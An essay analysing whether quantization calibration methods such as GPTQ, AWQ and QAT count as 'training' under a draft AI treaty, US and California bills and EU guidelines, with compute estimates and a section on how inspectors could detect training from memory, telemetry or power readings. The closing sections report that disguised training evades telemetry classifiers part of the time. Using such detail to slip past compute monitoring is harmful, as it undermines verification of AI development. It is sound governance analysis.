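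MeZO also shows how little information learning requires. Someone who has the original weights can reconstruct a fine-tuned model from a random seed and one slope per step, which take up less than 0.1 MB for a model with 66 billion parameters. The training data influences the model only through these 20,000 slopes. AWQ takes 4,096 averages from a layer with 4,096 inputs, so five such layers use more numbers than that. The amount of information a procedure takes from its data therefore can't distinguish calibration from learning.

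MEMIT, a method for changing facts stored in a model, resembles GPTQ even more closely. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced it, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats it as the representative method of its kind. MEMIT views a layer as a memory. The input for a subject, such as Michael Jordan, is a key, and the layer's output is the value stored under that key. To make the model believe that Jordan plays baseball, MEMIT looks for weights that minimize the sum of two errors:

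- the squared change in the outputs for ordinary inputs
- the squared difference between the outputs for the new keys and their new values

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) calls these two aims preservation and memorization. GPTQ has only the first, plus a grid. MEMIT's solution is a formula:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the weights, and K₁ holds the new keys. R is the difference between the new values and the layer's old outputs for those keys. C₀ comes from a sample of ordinary inputs and is proportional to XXᵀ, the matrix that GPTQ computes from its calibration text.

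Suppose C₀ is the matrix from the two-weight example, and the row should output 1 for a new key, (1, −1). With weights of 0.4 and 0.4, it outputs 0, so R is 1. The formula changes the weights to 0.88 and −0.08, which raises the output for the new key to 0.95 and keeps the output for the input (1, 1) at 0.8. If the developer had asked for the old output, R would have been 0 and the weights would not have changed. MEMIT fits the target argument exactly because everything new enters through R.

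MEMIT used this formula to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and from 25.8% to 89.7% on rephrased questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

MEMIT does use backward passes, but only to find its targets. Before changing any weights, it uses gradient descent to find the value that makes the model give the new answer. Later work has tried to do without this step:

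- *MobiEdit* (2025) estimates the gradient from forward passes, much as MeZO does, so that editing can run on phone chips that support nothing else.
- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaces the search with a formula in a similar method that edits one fact at a time. The new answer reached the model's ten most likely words, while gradient descent brought it to first place.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) describes almost any change to the weights as a step of gradient descent. For a desired change Δ, the loss is defined as minus the sum of each weight times its entry in Δ. The gradient of this loss is −Δ, so one step of size 1 makes exactly the desired change. Even RTN can be described as a step of gradient descent in this way.

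### When copying a model's own outputs teaches it something

The target argument fits all these cases better than the presence of a backward pass does, but it faces two objections. The first is that it depends on the developer's intentions and inputs, not on what the computer does. GPTQ runs the same code whether it starts from the original weights or from newly fitted ones. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) likewise differs from other QAT only in its loss.

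This objection is partly right, but the target is part of the objective that the computer minimizes, not only an intention. One can test what the target is by running the procedure without the quantization grid. GPTQ and QAD then return the original weights whatever text they use, while QAT on new labels moves the weights away from their original values.

The other objection is that distillation from the same model also passes. This seems acceptable for QAD, which may train on billions of tokens but is meant to preserve the original model. However, a model's own outputs can also carry new information. *QF* (2025) describes Quick Feedforward learning, which gives a model an instruction with a question and records its activations. It then uses a formula to change the weights so that the model can answer the question without the instruction. The target comes from the same model and there is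 no backward pass, yet the weights now contain information that previously had to be in the prompt.

*Learning without training* (2025) shows that, for a given query, changing one layer's weights can have the same effect as adding text to the prompt. Suppose a row has weights (0.4, 0.4), and its inputs are (1, 0) without the extra text and (1, 1) with it. The row outputs 0.4 without the text and 0.8 with it. Changing the weights to (0.8, 0.4) gives an output of 0.8 without the text. Other queries require different changes, so making the effect permanent and general takes more work.

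Mitchell's checkers program also learns partly from its own outputs. It rates each position by a weighted sum of six counts, such as the number of black pieces. Its target for a position is its own rating of a later position, and it uses the game's result only when the game ends. A developer could also have a language model answer thousands of questions, discard the wrong answers and train the model on the rest. The model would have written all the answers it trained on, but the selection would add information.

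The target argument therefore has to be narrower. A procedure merely copies the original model if it is designed to match that model's outputs on the same inputs and nobody has filtered those outputs for quality. GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and QAD meet this condition, but Quick Feedforward learning, MEMIT and QAT on new labels do not.

Even the narrower version has a weakness. It describes what would happen without a grid, but users get a model whose weights have been rounded to the grid. The difference is large at 2 bits, where calibrating Phi-4-mini on mathematics instead of web text roughly tripled the share of school math problems it solved. A developer might also use calibration to remove a behavior. If the calibration text never led the model to refuse a request, quantization would do little to preserve its refusals of dangerous requests. The target would still be the original model's outputs,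 but the quantized model could be less safe.

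## How do treaty drafts and laws define training, and does calibration fit?

No treaty limits AI training yet, but drafters have written several definitions of it, and some laws count the computing power used in training. Whether these texts cover calibration depends on a few words in each, such as "optimizes", "learns" or "exposing". None of them mentions GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant, and no court or agency is known to have applied them to these methods. The conclusions below about particular methods are therefore interpretation.

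### The draft agreement's "training run"

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. No government has proposed the draft. MIRI's *Summary* presents it as one example of what countries could sign. Article II defines a training run as a computational process that

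- "optimizes an AI's parameters", which include its weights and biases, and
- does so with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods".

The definition does not require data, a backward pass or any gain in ability. Another version of the draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run in the same words in its Article II.

GPTQ fits this definition literally. It chooses weights that keep the layer reconstruction error low, which is optimization in the engineering sense. It is arguably gradient-based, since it computes second derivatives. Even if that stretches the term, GPTQ chooses grid values greedily, one column at a time, which is a search method by Domingos's textbook account.

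RTN doesn't fit. Rounding each weight to its nearest grid value minimizes the rounding error, but the computer doesn't search for that value or learn it. SmoothQuant probably doesn't fit either, because it computes its scaling factors from a formula. The developer does try a few values of α, but that is a weak reason to call the whole procedure a search.

AWQ is harder to classify. It literally searches, trying out values of α, a hyperparameter that governs how the weights are computed but isn't itself a weight. The draft lists "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" among its examples of training runs. AWQ's search does update parameters, but it is tiny. A developer's lawyer would argue that the drafters wrote "large-scale" to exclude small searches. A lawyer for a suspicious government would reply that the examples illustrate the definition without narrowing it.

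Quantization-aware training (QAT) is clearly a training run, since it changes weights by gradient descent. So is quantization-aware distillation (QAD). QAD and GPTQ both aim to keep the original model's behavior, but the definition classifies them differently because it depends on technique.

It also covers the gradient descent in *CafeQ*, which uses no data. On a literal reading, a developer who ran that method would be conducting a training run.

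The draft defines post-training as any training run that comes after pre-training. If GPTQ is a training run, it is also post-training, and the lower of the draft's two limits on computing power applies to it. But countries need no approval for runs below a certain size, so the label affects only very large calibration runs.

### Restrictions on quantization research

The draft agreement also restricts research, but its two versions do so differently. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* version covers improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise either capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Quantization is meant to make models cheaper to deploy.

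It is less clear whether quantization is a method used to *create* models. Article II defines such methods broadly and excludes only those that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Quantization changes the parameters, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. Some developers also quantize as part of making a model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V4. Under this version, a paper like *G2PTQ* or *REAL-Q* would probably be restricted research. An international body would then decide whether to monitor or ban such work, and no country could help with banned research, including by publishing or teaching it. Developers could still use GPTQ freely, even if research to improve it broke the rules.

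The version by Scher and colleagues is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It covers research on training methods only if that research would greatly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". It omits the words about deployment and use, and MIRI's summary quotes this narrower wording. GPTQ reduces the computational resources needed to run a model, which are different from those needed to develop one.

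Two arguments could still bring quantization research under the ban. First, reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of answers, so faster generation also makes development cheaper. DeepSeek used 4-bit weights for this step. The saving would have to be dramatic to count, and quantization alone may not achieve that. Second, the commentary that Scher and colleagues attach to the article goes further than the article itself. They explain that the ban would need to cover advances in algorithms for inference, which means running a finished model.

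The other argument concerns verification. The draft requires countries to place any group of chips in a monitored facility if its computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which holds the weights of a model with 640 billion parameters at 16 bits or about 2.5 trillion at 4 bits. Better quantization would therefore let people run much larger models outside the monitored facilities. But Scher and colleagues set the memory limit to prevent secret training spread over many sites, not to prevent people from running existing models, so this argument isn't very strong.

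### "Learns from data": the US Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest training runs every quarter. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its explicitly open-ended list of examples includes unsupervised learning during pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback during fine-tuning.

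The definition doesn't say what "learns" means. It excludes RTN, which uses no data, and includes QAT on new labels. Whether it covers GPTQ depends on what "learns" means, but the wording favors exclusion because it requires the *model* to learn. If anything learns from GPTQ's calibration text, it is the quantization program. The same reasoning applies to AWQ and SmoothQuant, which use less information from their calibration samples.

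A reader could object that the program stores its results in the model's weights, as every training algorithm does. Gradient descent is also a program separate from the model. The grammatical argument therefore needs the evidence that calibrated models gain no new abilities, and that evidence is only indirect.

The question has little practical importance now. A November 2024 copy of the AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not finalized. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for the proposal, has since been repealed, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Even if finalized, the rule would have applied only to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. According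 to the Federal Register, the department believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

### How one bill changed its definition of fine-tuning

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess and limit the risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before the bill passed, legislators changed its definition of fine-tuning in a way that matters for calibration.

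The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 2024 version of the bill, which defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights after its initial training "by training the model with new data". This definition is circular because it relies on the word "training" without explaining it, so anyone who thinks that GPTQ isn't training can also conclude that it isn't fine-tuning. Developers who calibrate on a sample of the model's original training data could argue that they aren't fine-tuning because the data isn't new.

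By June, the definition of fine-tuning was no longer circular. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model "by exposing it to additional data". GPTQ does this. AWQ and SmoothQuant also meet the description, since their scaling factors depend on the calibration text. Test-time quantization (TTQ) meets it every time a user submits a prompt.

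The new wording dropped the only term that had excluded calibration. The drafters probably didn't intend to cover calibration. They seem to have wanted a plain-language description of ordinary fine-tuning, and "exposing" a model to data sounds like one.

In SB 1047 the broad definition would have done little harm, because the bill treated modified copies alike in most respects. It called them covered model derivatives, and the term included

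- unmodified copies,
- copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", and
- copies that someone had fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power.

A GPTQ copy of a covered model belongs in the third group if calibration is fine-tuning and in the second if it isn't. The developer's duty to assess the risks and put safeguards in place was the same for both groups. Only fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have made the copy a separate covered model.

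RTN exposes a small gap in this scheme. The bill defined a post-training modification as one that changes a model's *capabilities*. Rounding a model to 8 bits changes nearly all of its weights but barely changes its performance. The resulting copy is neither unmodified nor fine-tuned, and its capabilities have not noticeably changed. A court would surely have treated it as a derivative anyway, because otherwise a developer could have escaped the law by converting a file.

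### Which computing power counts in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and stricter duties for providers of models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a provider has to know which operations to count.

The Act defines training data as data for training a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and validation data partly as data for tuning its "non-learnable parameters". GPTQ's calibration text resembles training data under these definitions, because GPTQ fits the weights to it. AWQ's calibration text is closer to validation data, because AWQ uses it to tune α. But both definitions presuppose training, so we can't use them to decide whether calibration is training.

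The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more specific. For models without systemic risk, training compute means all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must count cumulative compute, including compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributed to those capabilities, "in particular" any that contributed directly to parameter updates.

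GPTQ is classified differently under these two standards. Its forward passes produce the Hessian, which determines how every weight changes, so the compute contributes directly to updating the parameters. But GPTQ is meant to lose as little performance as possible, not to enhance the model, and the quantized model is usually slightly worse than the original.

| Operations | Contribute to parameter updates? | Intended to enhance capabilities? |
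|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | yes | yes |
| QAT on new labels | yes | yes |
| QAD | yes | no, they preserve them |
| GPTQ's forward passes and rounding | yes, read literally | no, they preserve them |
| RTN's division and rounding | yes, read literally | no |
| Testing the finished model | no | no |

RTN's place in the table suggests that the literal reading is too broad. Dividing a weight by a scale and rounding it updates a parameter in the everyday sense, but machine-learning engineers normally use "parameter update" to mean one step of a training algorithm. That meaning covers QAT but not RTN, and probably not GPTQ, which goes through the weights only once. The guidelines' method of estimating compute fits this narrower meaning, since it multiplies the operations in a full forward-and-backward pass by the number of passes.

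A provider could not rely on the exception for "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations, even though He et al. compare calibration data to a diagnostic test. The exception is for processes that leave capabilities as they are. Calibration-based quantization rewrites the weights, and at 2 bits the calibration text can determine whether a model still solves math problems.

Providers can mostly ignore the problem because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and a calibration sample is tiny compared with the pre-training text.

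#### When someone else quantizes the model

The guidelines mention quantization by name in a passage on what counts as one model. Techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging weights make it hard to tell whether a provider has one model or several. The European Commission therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that releases a model in 16 bits and later in 4 bits has one set of duties covering both versions.

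Most quantized copies on the internet come from someone other than the original developer. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

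No calibration run comes close to the one-third threshold, and neither does most QAT. Nvidia's QAD run for Dory1.0-4B used about 0.2% as many tokens as the model's earlier training. People who publish GPTQ or AWQ copies of open models are therefore not providers under this rule, whether or not calibration counts as training.

The one-third rule is only an indication, though. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modified model differs significantly from the original in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Heavy quantization can make such a difference with very little compute. For example, Phi-4-mini lost most of its ability to solve school math problems when Sukthanker and colleagues quantized it to 2 bits using web text, which is surely a significant change in capabilities. The Commission presumably had gains or new dangers in mind, but its wording covers losses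 too. A quantized model that no longer refused dangerous requests but kept most of its abilities would be a more serious case, because its systemic risk would have risen.

The small amount of compute used to quantize a model doesn't exempt the copy from the rules. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, concludes that smaller or more efficient variants remain general-purpose models if the larger original met the test. For quantization, this agrees with the guidelines, which include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a model starts from. For distillation, it is harder to reconcile with them, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model. A QAD copy has the original as its teacher but also starts from the original's weights, so the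 original's compute should still count.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, can amend them at any time, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third rule and adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports a further set of questions and answers on definitions and compute thresholds from the Commission's AI Office. Neither announces different treatment for quantization.

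### Newer American laws

California replaced SB 1047 with a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not define training. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Calibration would count only if it were a material modification. "Material" suggests a change that matters, so making a 4-bit copy that behaves almost exactly like the original hardly qualifies, though making a 2-bit copy might. Either way, calibration adds almost nothing to the total.

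The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to addressing quantization. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which it defined as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. QAD fits this definition fairly well. GPTQ fits it partly, because it uses the outputs of the original model's layers as its target, but a GPTQ copy has as many parameters as the original and is smaller only in bytes. The definition also requires that someone "train" the smaller model, so it doesn't settle whether calibration is training. Distilled models were covered only if they cost more than $5 million in compute, which excluded a GPTQ run of a few hours on one chip. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53.

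The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligent systems and others with certain listed traits. Under such a ban, it would not matter whether quantization is training, because a quantized copy would be illegal if it still had the traits.

### How interpreters would resolve the doubt

If countries adopted the draft agreement and then disagreed about whether GPTQ counts as training, they would turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it, and the United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 31 calls for reading a treaty's terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

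**Ordinary meaning.** The draft's wording favors including GPTQ. The draft is a technical document, and engineers use "optimize" for any procedure that searches for the lowest value of some error measure. GPTQ does this, because it looks for low error among the weights that the grid allows. A defender of GPTQ could argue that in everyday speech, to optimize something is to make it as good as possible, and that GPTQ does not optimize the weights because they were better before it changed them.

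The draft's examples of training are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large hyperparameter searches, self-play (a system practicing against itself) and curriculum training (using examples that get harder over time). Developers use all of these to make a model more capable. Lawyers often read a general phrase as covering only things similar to the examples that accompany it, which favors excluding calibration because it is not much like these. That argument is weaker than usual here because the general phrase comes first and "including" introduces the examples, an order drafters often use to broaden a definition.

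Other parts of the draft offer better support for excluding calibration. Its definition of methods used to create frontier models refers to methods that *change* parameters, whereas a training run must *optimize* them. An interpreter would assume that the drafters chose different words for a reason, so changing the weights is not enough to count as training. This confirms that RTN is outside the definition, but it doesn't exclude GPTQ. The draft's rules for monitoring chips also distinguish between training new AI models and running existing ones, which is permitted. Calibration is closer to the second because it prepares an existing model to run.

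**Object and purpose.** Article I commits countries not to develop superintelligence and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. The preamble adds a second aim, preserving access to the benefits of AI. GPTQ serves that second aim by making permitted models cheaper to run, and there is little sign that it makes any model more capable. Scher and colleagues also explain that they limited post-training to prevent large modifications of existing models. A procedure designed to reproduce the original model's outputs is not a large modification in any sense they would worry about.

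But the same purpose can also support a broad reading. In their notes on the definition of AI, Scher and colleagues warn that a narrow definition might encourage researchers to invent methods that technically fall outside it. The phrase "other search/learning methods" is evidently meant to prevent this. It covers MeZO, which teaches a model new tasks using only forward passes. Excluding every method without a backward pass would exclude MeZO too, so an exclusion for GPTQ has to rest on the method's purpose, which is harder for an inspector to see than its technique.

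Article 32 of the Convention allows interpreters to look at the drafting history if the meaning is still unclear or if the result would be absurd. Calling each of hundreds of routine quantization jobs a training run would be odd but hardly absurd, because countries would not have to report runs that small. Under Article 31, the way countries apply a treaty can show what they agree it means, but here later practice would reveal little. If no country reported its GPTQ runs, this might mean that countries did not regard them as training, or only that the runs were too small to report.

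A good-faith interpreter would probably leave GPTQ out of the definition of training, because the examples and the purpose outweigh a literal reading of "optimizes". The same reasoning excludes AWQ and SmoothQuant more easily. It can't exclude QAD, although QAD also preserves an existing model, because gradient descent on a model's weights plainly fits the wording of the definition, and purpose can settle the meaning only where the text is unclear.

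Under the draft, the final decision on whether calibration counts as training would be political. A country that suspects a violation asks the other side for an explanation, which is due within five days. If that fails, it can take the matter to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so neither country could impose its reading. A technical body could settle the question in advance by proposing changes to technical definitions or authorizing exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, unless a council member vetoes them. Otherwise, the ambiguity could become dangerous if a calibration run exceeded the limits, because the draft presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond those limits is aimed at superintelligence and permits sabotage or military action as a last resort.

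Different bodies interpret the domestic texts, but they use similar methods. American courts start from the ordinary meaning of a statute and read its terms in context. The EU's Court of Justice considers wording, context and objectives together. In the table, "literally" means that the answer follows from the words alone and that context or purpose might reverse it.

| Text and status | Deciding words | RTN | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ | QAT |
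|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (no government has proposed it) | "optimizes an AI's parameters" | no | probably not | arguable | literally yes, probably no in context | yes |
| US Commerce Department rule (proposed 2024, not finalized by that November) | model "learns from data" | no | probably not | probably not | doubtful | yes |
| SB 1047, March 2024 (superseded) | "training the model with new data" | no | probably not | probably not | doubtful | yes |
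| SB 1047, June 2024 (later vetoed) | "exposing it to additional data" | no | literally yes | literally yes | literally yes | yes |
| EU guidelines, parameter updates (not binding) | "directly contributing to parameter updates" | literally yes | literally yes | literally yes | literally yes | yes |
| EU guidelines, capabilities (not binding) | intended to enhance capabilities | no | no | no | no | yes on new labels, doubtful for QAD |
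| SB 53 (in force) | "material modifications" | probably not | probably not | probably not | probably not, except perhaps at 2 bits | yes, as fine-tuning |

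## How much compute does each method use, and could an inspector tell them apart?

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a calibration run is normally thousands of times too small to even require a report. Whether calibration counts as training matters in practice only if a rule covers runs that small, or if inspectors have to classify the activity they observe.

### The draft's thresholds

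The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 FLOP up to the ban | developer reports the run in advance, and inspectors monitor it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | banned |

If quantization counts as training, the lower ban would apply to anyone who quantizes a finished model. The draft also treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training.

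The draft counts either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A million 4-bit multiplications count as a million, so a developer can't discount them on the grounds that chips perform them faster than 16-bit ones. A million 32-bit multiplications would probably count as two million, because the draft rates a chip's capacity by multiplying its speed by the number of bits.

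### Compute for calibration

Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in 4.2 hours on one A100, a chip that can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Even at full speed throughout, the run would have used

4.2 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 = 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP

which is about 2,100 times below the reporting threshold.

The true figure is lower still. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. GPTQ runs its 262,144 calibration tokens through every block twice, which comes to

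2 × 2 × 175 billion × 262,144 = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP

Computing the Hessians adds about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, since a layer with n inputs needs roughly 2n² operations per token. Inverting and factorizing them adds 0.2 × 10^17. GPTQ's distinctive step, rounding the weights and spreading the errors, accounts for about 1% of the arithmetic. The total is about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so the chip averaged about 8% of its peak speed.

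We can estimate the other methods' compute in the same way. For the next table, we assume that each method quantizes OPT-175B and that the three calibration methods all use GPTQ's sample.

| Method | Main work | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | a few operations per weight | about 10^12 | 10 billion times smaller |
| SmoothQuant | one forward pass | 9 × 10^16 | 110,000 times smaller |
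| GPTQ | two forward passes and the Hessians | 3.6 × 10^17 | 28,000 times smaller |
| AWQ | about 21 forward passes | 1.9 × 10^18 | 5,000 times smaller |
| QAD, 300 million tokens | forward and backward passes, plus the teacher | 4.2 × 10^20 | 24 times smaller |
| QAT, 10 billion tokens | forward and backward passes | 1.05 × 10^22 | slightly larger |

AWQ uses more arithmetic than GPTQ because it tries 20 scalings of every layer, though in practice its smaller sample narrows the gap.

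PTQ methods that use gradients cost more, but they also stay well below the threshold. Forward and backward passes over YAQA's largest sample, about 130 million tokens, would take about 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 180 times less than 10^22. (YAQA's own matrix calculations would add to this.)

### Compute for QAT

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat as a basic physical constraint on anyone trying to hide training. Two operations per weight for the forward pass and four for the backward pass give the usual estimate:

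training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, QAT on a 70-billion-parameter model reaches the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP at about 24 billion tokens and the post-training ban of 10^23 FLOP at about 240 billion. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) also runs the original model forward to get its predictions, which raises the formula's multiplier from 6 to 8, so the same model reaches the reporting threshold at about 18 billion tokens.

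If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts only those weights, called active parameters. With 32 billion active parameters, QAT on 100 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would have to report it.

Many QAD runs are smaller. Nvidia's run for the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super V1, on 0.3 billion tokens, comes to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Its run for Dory1.0-4B, on 10 billion tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Neither would need a report under the draft, but a larger model or a longer run can easily cross the threshold.

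The thresholds therefore make the definition of training unimportant for nearly all calibration runs, but not for QAT.

### When small runs matter

If a rule sets no minimum amount of compute, the amount a method uses can't settle whether the rule covers it. For instance, a country might forbid any further training of a particular dangerous model while allowing people to keep using it. Whether making a 4-bit copy with GPTQ is legal would then depend on what "training" means.

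A license that lets a data center run models but not train them would raise the same problem, because operators often need to quantize a model before they can serve it cheaply, and they might want to do so on the chips that will run it. The problem would also arise with the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, which separates running existing models from training new ones.

Countries could also lower the thresholds later. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at any given scale more capable over time, and nobody knows what scale becomes dangerous. Many recent models are not far above the strictest limit. The report's estimates are about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. If countries cut the reporting threshold a hundredfold, to 10^20 FLOP, both of the Nvidia runs above would need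 a report, but GPTQ on OPT-175B would still be about 280 times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch that GPTQ run would also catch student projects, such as training a 100-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens.

Even hundreds of GPTQ runs added together would fall well short of 10^22 FLOP. Reaching that total would take about 28,000 runs on models the size of OPT-175B. Li and colleagues counted more than 360 recipes for recent open models. If each used as much compute as one of those runs, together they would use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

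Test-time quantization (TTQ) is the exception, because it requantizes the weights for every prompt. Requantizing takes about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token prompt, so a service would need about 22 billion such prompts to reach the threshold. But TTQ takes its measurements from the ordinary forward pass that answers the prompt. If an inspector counted that pass as part of the run, 71 million prompts would be enough, and a popular service could reach that number quickly. The draft doesn't define when separate computations count as one run. Treating each prompt as a separate run seems more sensible, since TTQ returns to the same original weights each time.

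### What an inspector could observe

QAT and GPTQ differ in more than size. The table compares them with serving, which means running a finished model for users.

| | Serving | GPTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model | forward only | forward only, one block at a time | forward and backward, over and over |
| Matrix factorizations | none | one for each layer | none with the usual optimizers |
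| Extra memory | a record of each user's text so far | activations and Hessians for one block | gradients and optimizer state for every weight |
| Traffic between chips | activations, if the model is split up | none needed | gradients at every update, if several chips share the work |
| Writing of final weights | none | once per layer | after every update |

For a large model, memory use alone distinguishes QAT from GPTQ. QAT's master weights and optimizer state take 12 bytes per weight, which is 2.1 TB for OPT-175B. Holding that would require 27 chips with 80 GB each, not counting activations. GPTQ quantized the same model on one such chip. The difference is smaller for small models and for QAT methods that train only part of a model.

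The methods also differ in timing. GPTQ processed each of OPT-175B's 96 blocks once, taking an average of 2.6 minutes per block. QAT revisits every layer at every update, which meant about 5,000 times in Google's run for Gemma 3.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider whether inspectors could detect training by monitoring changes to the weights in a chip's memory. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that development would take less than three years, but they say it is unclear how to implement such monitoring or how reliable it would be.

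Calibration makes it harder to design a monitor that detects training. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever weights changed would also flag GPTQ, TTQ and even RTN. Counting the changes could work better, but the count depends on which copy of the weights is monitored, because GPTQ corrects a working copy many times and writes the final integers only once. A few minutes of these corrections could look like training, but the whole run would not, because the changes move through the model from the first block to the last and never return to an earlier one.

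Numerical precision is a worse signal. Scher and Thiergart rate it low because developers sometimes train large models in low precision too. Nvidia's Dory1.0-4B, trained mostly with 4-bit multiplications, is a more extreme example than any available to them in 2024. Calibration also makes precision harder to interpret, since GPTQ uses high-precision arithmetic to produce low-precision weights.

Some of the other controls they discuss would restrict QAT but leave GPTQ alone:

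- Limits on the speed of connections between groups of chips would hinder the exchange of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider these highly feasible. GPTQ needs only one chip.
- Networks that let data flow in only one direction, from chips holding early layers to chips holding later ones, would block an ordinary backward pass. GPTQ also works from the first block to the last.
- Software that refuses to run backward passes would stop QAT directly. Scher and Thiergart rate this low, with a development time of 2 to 15 years, and think it may be impossible because a backward pass is mathematically similar to other operations.

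A government that adopted these controls would in effect define training by the backward pass, regardless of the treaty's wording. The controls would also fail to cover MeZO, because it fine-tunes models using only forward passes.

### Classifying work from power and telemetry

Inspectors may not be allowed to see code or weights, so researchers have tried to recognize training from the physical behavior of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

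Training was harder to detect when operators disguised it. After Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full knowledge of an earlier classifier, an improved version detected 43% to 87% of the training that used disguises it had not seen before. Training spread over several chips was detected at least 99.6% of the time, partly because of the traffic between the chips. All of these results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require secure hardware.

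In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current readings, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, which appears as a brief dip in the recording because the chip draws less power while it is mostly moving data.

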